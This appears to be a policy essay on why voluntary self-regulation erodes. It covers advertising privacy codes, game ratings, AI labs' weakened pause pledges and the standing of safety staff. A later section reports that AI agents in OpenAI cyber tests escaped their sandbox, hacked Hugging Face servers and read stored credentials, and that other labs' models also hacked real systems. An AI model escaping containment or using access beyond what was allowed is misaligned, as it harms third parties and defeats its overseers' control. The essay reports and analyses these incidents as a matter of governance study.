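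Openly repealing a voluntary rule is risky because it can remind legislators why they wanted a law. A firm can instead reword the rule so that it requires less, which outsiders will notice only if they compare the old and new texts. It can also keep the text but stop following it, and outsiders may not find out without an audit. If the rule belongs to an industry body, a firm can leave that body, so the rule stays the same but covers fewer firms.

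### The Network Advertising Initiative

Advertising networks place ads on many unrelated websites, and in the late 1990s they followed people from one site to the next mainly with cookies, small files that identify a person's browser. The FTC invited the networks to discuss self-regulation in the spring of 1999, and that November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative at an FTC workshop. Under the principles they agreed to in July 2000, people could opt out of profiling, and the networks would not use sensitive medical or financial data about identifiable people. The networks also promised either independent enforcement or published audits.

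The threat of a law was real, as the FTC (2000) had asked Congress in May 2000 to set minimum standards for online privacy. Two months later, the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the networks' principles but recommended a "backstop" law. The member networks accounted for more than 90 percent of the industry's revenue and ads, but the FTC warned that self-regulation could not deal with newcomers, bad actors or "drop-outs". Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that industries would stop trying to regulate themselves if the FTC asked for a law even when they cooperated.

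The FTC changed course under a new chairman, Muris, who said in October 2001 that "we need more law enforcement, not more laws" (*Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris 2001). He promised to spend 50 percent more on privacy, but thought nobody yet knew how to write a good general law. He said the recent financial privacy law had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". According to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*, most people involved in the debate had expected Congress to vote on a privacy law, probably in 2002, but Congress did not pass one.

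Dixon (2007) reconstructed the group's membership in *The Network Advertising Initiative* from archived copies of its website. From 2002, companies could join as associates without having to follow the group's principles.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
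| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

The drop from 12 members to five is weaker evidence of erosion than it looks. Muris spoke only a month before the November 2001 count, and until he did, most observers expected a law. The dot-com crash was also putting advertising companies out of business. The parent company of one member, MatchLogic, went bankrupt that September, and two other members, 24/7 Media and Real Media, merged.

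The next year's figures are more telling because L90 and 24/7, full members in 2001, were associates in 2002. They were still in business and wanted to keep the connection, but no longer accepted the duties of full membership. The two remaining full members included DoubleClick, one of the largest networks, so the share of ads the rules covered probably fell less sharply than the number of full members.

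Enforcement faded too. The group had hired TRUSTe, a company that certifies privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported receiving 30 complaints, all about the cookies that recorded a person's choice to opt out. From 2003 it published only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 only their total, and from September 2006 nothing. TRUSTe was an associate member of the group in 2005. Dixon found no public sign that it had ever carried out audits.

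The principles had not changed since 2000, and new technology also made them less useful. Opting out did not stop newer tracking methods such as Flash cookies, which video software stored separately from ordinary cookies.

The group revived when the FTC returned to the subject. Several companies joined or said they would after the FTC scheduled a public meeting for November 2007, and the group issued new principles in 2008. According to *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, by the digital rights group CDT, FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned soon afterwards that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked. Dixon concluded that the industry supported self-regulation "only when alternatives are under consideration". Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, campaigns for stronger privacy protection, but the timing of the revival supports this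 conclusion.

Other privacy programmes from the same years followed a similar path. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included IBM and Ford, lasted about two years. The Online Privacy Alliance began with more than 60 companies and associations, but Gellman and Dixon found little sign of activity after 2001. These groups could form again within months if a threat returned, whereas a privacy bill that lost momentum could take years to recover. An industry can therefore gain a lot from a rule it follows only while legislators are paying attention.

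### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked every website a person visited not to track them. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011, according to the technology site LWN. That September the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, formed a group to work out how websites should respond to the request.

On February 23, 2012, the Obama administration announced that companies delivering nearly 90 percent of behavioural ads, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, had agreed to comply. According to the White House's *We Can’t Wait*, the FTC could enforce the commitment and the administration would work with Congress on a privacy law. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the industry, described its promise more loosely. According to *Re: White House event*, an email to the W3C group, the alliance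 would "add browser-based header signals to the set of tools" for expressing preferences under its own principles. That wording let the industry's principles determine what the request meant.

Microsoft then decided that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the request by default. Advertisers had offered to respect people's choices, and the default would cover millions of people who had not made one. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed a handful of people from industry, government and privacy groups about the talks. All the participants they interviewed, including privacy advocates and industry representatives, called Microsoft's decision a disaster for the group.

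In July 2013 the W3C group rejected the alliance's counterproposal, which would have let companies keep recording general interests such as travel, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The alliance left in September, and Mastria (2013) wrote in its withdrawal letter that it no longer believed the group could develop a workable solution. After more than two years, the group had not agreed on a definition of "tracking". The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, as Jia (2019) announced, "adoption has not proceeded".

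A fading threat explains only part of this failure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2012) records a hearing that June on whether self-regulation was adequate, so Congress was still interested when Microsoft's decision upset the talks. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried more about competitors using the standard against them than about privacy advocates. But no law backed the talks, and Tene and Hughes noted that participants therefore lost nothing by stalling. Congress never passed the promised law. The FTC also had little to enforce, because the companies had agreed to honour a request whose meaning nobody had settled.

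### Video game ratings

The video game industry set up a ratings board in 1994 under threat of a federal law, and the board was still operating 25 years later. Its history after senators dropped their bill shows that a rating label can last without changing what shops do.

After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the FTC began sending unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy games rated M ("mature"), which the board considers suitable from age 17. It ran similar tests for tickets to R-rated films and for music with an explicit-content warning. The table shows how often the children succeeded. A dash means that the survey covered only games or that a comparable figure is missing.

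| Survey | M-rated games | Tickets to R-rated films | Music with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 83% |
| 2005 | 42% | – | – |
| 2008 | 20% | – | – |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

The figures up to 2003 come from the FTC's third survey, and the 2008 figure comes from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. Six years after the ratings began, most shops were ignoring them. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade group, wrote in *FTC Survey* that the first results "unpleasantly surprised" the industry.

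Shops improved while under new pressure. The FTC kept publishing results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported that by early 2006 many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban the sale of violent games to minors. Large chains responded more than small shops. In its 2005 survey, the FTC found that national chains sold M-rated games to 35 percent of the children who tried to buy them, while local and regional sellers sold them to 63 percent. A chain has more to lose from bad publicity and can train all its cashiers the same way.

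In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, ruling that games are protected speech. This removed most of the threat of similar laws. If shops had been refusing children only because they feared a ban, sales to them should have started to rise. In the spring of 2012 the FTC found that 13 percent of children could buy M-rated games, the same as before the ruling. This is the best evidence here that a voluntary rule can outlast a threat, although a slow decline in compliance might not have shown up within a year.

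Shops were stricter about some products than others. FTC surveys found that in 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy M-rated games but sold R-rated films on DVD to 51 percent of those who tried. In the winter of 2010–11, it had sold music with a parental advisory label to 77 percent. Shops may have been stricter about games because lawmakers had concentrated on them.

### Why some rules last

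The clearest difference between the game ratings and the advertising rules is that other businesses could punish a game publisher for leaving. Large retailers would not stock unrated games, and the makers of the main consoles also required a rating, so a publisher that left the system would have lost most of its sales. Dixon could find nothing that an advertising network lost by leaving the Network Advertising Initiative, and some companies left and later rejoined.

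The game ratings were also cheaper to keep than the advertising rules. Once the board had hired staff and set procedures, and shops had trained their cashiers, rating another game cost little compared with making it. Sunk costs like these make abandoning a system less tempting. The advertising rules restricted the tracking that the networks sold, so complying could cost the networks revenue every year.

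Customers mattered too. Parents buy many games and can use the ratings to choose them, whereas few web users had heard of the Network Advertising Initiative. Its members' paying customers were advertisers, many of whom wanted more tracking.

Formal procedures alone were not enough to sustain a voluntary programme. The Better Business Bureau's online privacy programme, which began in 1998, had monitoring, a way to settle disputes and a seal that companies could display. Several hundred companies took part in its early years, and it outlived most of its contemporaries. But interest faded, and it stopped accepting applications in 2007. A programme's own staff cannot make companies stay, though they may help it survive, as equal-opportunity officers did when President Reagan cut enforcement.

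Legal liability can make a public promise harder to break. Muris pledged to enforce companies' privacy promises while opposing a new law. The FTC had already taken action against GeoCities, a web-hosting company, for misrepresenting why it collected personal information. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the Network Advertising Initiative's code. The FTC could seek a fine only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case.

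This kind of liability punishes a company for breaking a promise but usually not for withdrawing it. A company that expects to fall short can leave the programme or rewrite its policy first, and AI companies can do the same with their safety pledges. The risk of being sued may also lead companies to make vaguer promises. Liability therefore protects a rule best when a retailer, a customer or a law also makes it costly to withdraw.

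## AI companies' safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have made their main safety pledges to the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and in their own safety frameworks. The strictest pledge was to stop developing or releasing a model if the company could not make it safe enough. By mid-2026, several companies had weakened that pledge, and Anthropic had dropped it.

### The White House commitments

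In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as helping people with biological weapons, share information about risks, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

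The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess from public documents whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

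Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The top six companies, which each scored at least 60 percent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 scored zero. Some of those 11 develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

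A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. A high score may partly reflect how good a company is at publishing, because Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports. One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust-and-safety teams, which outsiders can hardly judge from the company's own documents. Promises about internal resources, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, are similarly hard for outsiders to check.

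The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since the companies might have tested their models anyway. They don't show what happened after the threat of federal regulation faded either, because the evidence ends three weeks before President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### The Seoul commitments and the first frameworks

In May 2024, leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made more demanding promises at a government summit in Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

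The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for missing one. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by June 2026.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment and for halting development among their shared features. Without a commitment to halt, a company can continue even if its safeguards are not ready in time.

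### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3 included protections against people with modest resources who wanted help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill in the details later. It promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

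*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how an escape clause in a footnote to Anthropic's promise changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to regulate.

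Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions. The table gives the main changes up to May 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Broader escape clause; tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for two degrees of automated AI research |
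| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause; new public reports and goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

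Some early changes made Anthropic's policy easier to satisfy. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between tests and admitted several small lapses, including finishing tests three days late. It narrowed the level 3 security standard in the same month that it first used level 3 safeguards. Version 2.1, however, added a threshold.

The policy also produced safeguards, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had wanted an "internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a condition of launching a model. To meet level 3, its staff built increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but a voluntary rule could plausibly strengthen internal advocates for safety in this way, because a safety team that needs help from busy engineers in other departments can point out that the launch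 depends on it.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

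Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that governments would require similar safeguards from everyone by the time models became very dangerous. Its last reason was that no company could alone put the strongest safeguards in place. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

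Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its level 3 protections whatever its competitors do. It had previously promised stronger security against theft by states for more capable models, but now only recommends this to the industry. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a similar cost.

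Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two new documents. One is a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself in public. The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. The reports need review by outside experts only in limited circumstances.

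The new policy changes the position of Anthropic's safety staff. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards meant that work should stop. Now it leads to a published explanation and perhaps a board vote. Williams and Freund point out, however, that the old rule also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. Staff may find it easier to report a high risk when the report doesn't automatically halt a launch, though their finding then has less effect.

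The old thresholds had become hard to apply by the time of the rewrite. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop a case that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

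Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had a real measurement problem, but the change also freed it from a requirement it might soon have had to meet. In its favour, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but wrote in a personal capacity. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and doubted that a worrying Risk Report would get the same attention.

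Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which no other frontier company matched. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Williams and Freund thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They added that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

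Other critics felt misled. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. These accounts of private conversations rest mostly on the critics' own recollection. But Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and had failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, described the old commitments to pause as "implied", while others maintained that they had been stronger.

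The escape clause partly supports Anthropic's defence, since anyone who read the footnotes could see that the promise had conditions. But the new policy replaces strong default safeguards with weaker ones, so Anthropic now needs a reason to raise them rather than a reason to lower them.

### Changes at other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and surveyed the nine companies being graded, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

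The finding about pauses comes from individual reviewers' comments, not from a scored indicator. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the panel's members share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

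One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. His claim goes further than the companies' documents. Anthropic allows itself to continue in some dangerous circumstances but has not announced that it will.

Documents from two other companies do support the broader finding. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. However, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. It also kept its rule that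 the most dangerous models need safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews those safeguards, but senior leaders make the final decision.

Google DeepMind's pledge changed more gradually. In its first framework, in May 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The option of additional protocols made the promise weak from the start. In version 2.0, in February 2025, the company wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause.

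By April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had made competitors' conduct part of its assessment of misuse. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Google had in effect voided its earlier promise. This is debatable, because the framework still makes further development or release depend on Google's own judgement that the risk is acceptable.

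Google also tightened other parts of its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed stronger protection against insiders and new thresholds that require action before risks become severe. But the reviewer criticized Google for not saying who could block a release or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. Google employees who argue for safety therefore have little in the published framework to rely on in such a dispute.

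The evidence about Meta is weaker. The institute reports that a reviewer said Meta had also backslid on its commitments to pause, but it does not show the old and new wording as clearly as the other companies' documents do.

### Why the pledges weakened

The simplest explanation is that companies stopped fearing a federal law, and the dates mostly fit. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its softer wording on February 4, 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. OpenAI added its clause about competitors that April, and Anthropic dropped its promise the following February. But Anthropic had already widened its escape clause in October 2024, while Biden was still president. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier, although Anthropic had probably been working on the new version for longer than that.

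Other governments were also adding duties as companies weakened their promises. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union published a code of practice for the largest models. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies would have had little reason to do this if they had come to fear regulation less in general.

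The state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide much of what to promise in it. The laws therefore gave companies a legal reason to describe their risk management in more detail, but no comparable reason to keep a promise to pause. A duty to follow a published framework can even discourage companies from making strict promises, as can the risk of a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks for their legal duties. This leaves them freer to change their voluntary ones, although neither company has given that as its reason.

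Anthropic's explanation also differs from the usual theory of regulatory threats. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a firm restrains itself so that citizens will not seek a law. Anthropic said it wanted its policy to help bring about laws that would bind its competitors too. When federal legislation became unlikely, a company trying to forestall a law would have needed its promise less, and a company hoping for one would have found its promise harder to keep. Both would have been tempted to drop their promises at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the dates which motive mattered more.

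Competition best explains the new wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now allow for the possibility that a less careful developer will release a similar model. Google adds that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant company adopts them. The companies' recent support for a slowdown reflects the same reasoning. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that others could verify.

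But competition was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise. It may have had more hope then of a law that would restrain its competitors. In Dawson and Segerson's model of an industry facing a tax, companies that volunteer to cut their pollution keep doing so because the tax would take effect if one of them quit. AI companies faced no such penalty for abandoning a promise to pause. On this account, competition gave them a motive to drop the promise, and without a federal law they had one less reason to keep it.

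Badly specified thresholds are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Its difficulty with biological tests justified redefining the thresholds, but the company could have kept the promise and attached it to better ones. In May 2025, Anthropic had dealt with the same uncertainty by applying level 3 safeguards as a precaution. The impossibility of some safeguards was not a reason to drop the promise either, because Anthropic had made it precisely for cases where a model's capabilities exceeded its protections.

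The companies' response to the new Congress could help distinguish between these explanations. If they relaxed their pledges because they no longer feared a federal law, they should start to strengthen them in 2027 as such a law becomes more likely. If competition was the main reason, they will probably wait until a law also binds their competitors.

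## Safety staff in frontier AI companies from 2023 to 2026

A company's public safety pledges don't necessarily show how much it listens to its safety staff, who can gain influence even as the pledges weaken. In May 2024, OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments a few days after dissolving a team that studied how to control future AI systems. In late summer 2026, it paused training twice for safety reasons, then fired three safety employees on the day the second pause ended.

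Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because more of its internal disputes have reached the press. Safety staff at other companies may have had less influence and complained less in public.

### Measuring the standing of safety staff

Headcount is the simplest measure of safety staff's standing, but frontier AI companies rarely publish it. As with social media moderators, a total would also combine people who can challenge a decision with people who only carry it out. The computing power a company gives to safety research is more informative, because safety experiments need the same expensive chips as new products, and using chips for one leaves fewer for the other.

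The power to delay a release matters more for safety staff than access to executives, because executives can hear a warning and reject it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves that power with senior leaders, overseen by a board committee.

The last measure is freedom to dissent, meaning employees can object inside the company or in public without losing their jobs. A safety team can gain on one measure while losing on another.

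### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, to use over four years. The White House commitments followed two weeks later, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to a threat of regulation. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit researchers, which gave it another reason to make a large promise.

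That November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid". Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had led the push to remove him. According to Catacora's *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI* (2023), more than 730 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

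Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, so it is too simple to call the crisis a defeat for the cautious side of the company, as many people did. The crisis does show how much power OpenAI's employees had when nearly all of them acted together. Fortune (2023) noted that AI talent was in high demand, so their threat to leave was believable. They used this power to restore Altman, and many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares.

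Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, left the same month and suggested that the company was sowing division among its teams.

The threat of regulation was growing when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. California's Senate passed SB 1047 that month, and OpenAI was about to sign the Seoul commitments. The team's loss suggests that outside threats don't reliably strengthen safety staff. Later that month, OpenAI did give safety a formal place in the company's structure by creating a board committee on it.

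More people left OpenAI over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its governance staff, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI had left. This is one former employee's estimate, but few other headcounts are available. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for very capable AI, left that October, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

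Not everyone left in protest. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to work on AI alignment, but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Fortune (2024) reported both his departure and Brockman's leave until the end of the year.

Freedom to dissent improved in one respect. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from most of these agreements. Press coverage and staff anger are more likely to have caused this change than fear of a law, because it came within days of the report.

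### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also entered OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to complete their tests. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

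Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published this account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety.

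Sabin reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later admitted that some of these warnings "could have triggered an earlier response".

Any large company receives many warnings, and the ones that prove right are easier to find afterwards. But the two employees had warned about monitoring during tests, which is close to what went wrong. They had access to executives but could not delay anything.

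OpenAI faced some legal pressure that spring. On May 28 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its safety practices met California's new law and the European code of practice. The Commerce Department had issued its order against Anthropic only 15 days before OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. But that order concerned released models, so it gave OpenAI's executives little reason to expect a penalty for careless testing.

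### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's conduct changed within weeks of the incident. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and that the company had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

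On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, named the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent.

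The pause is good evidence that a voluntary rule can still restrain a company. OpenAI had kept this requirement when it loosened other parts of its framework in 2025, and the requirement took effect as soon as a model seemed to reach the critical level. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra was the first model to do so.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new safety monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed during development. OpenAI had also promised the Superalignment team a 20 percent share of computing power in 2023, but that was for the researchers' own experiments, whereas the 2026 figure measures the extra computing used to monitor models while other teams build them.

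OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The cancellation is the clearest sign that safety work could delay a product, though it does not show whether Jain's team had to persuade anyone.

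The company then began to write these practices into rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

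These rules give safety reviewers regular opportunities to object, but senior leaders still make the final decision.

### Public dissent at Anthropic and the pacing petition

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his shares would have vested. Giving them up suggests that he sincerely believed his warning, but does not show that it was correct.

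More unusually, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Several other employees endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hubinger was still leading the team in late November, so Anthropic tolerated his public criticism of its readiness.

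Days later Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Huamani and Chan noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that this agreement came after Coxon's resignation.

Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than his views. He had warned about dangerous AI for years, and he may have begun the essay, which is long and includes detailed proposals for treaties, before Coxon left. Some Anthropic investors wanted him to talk less about danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

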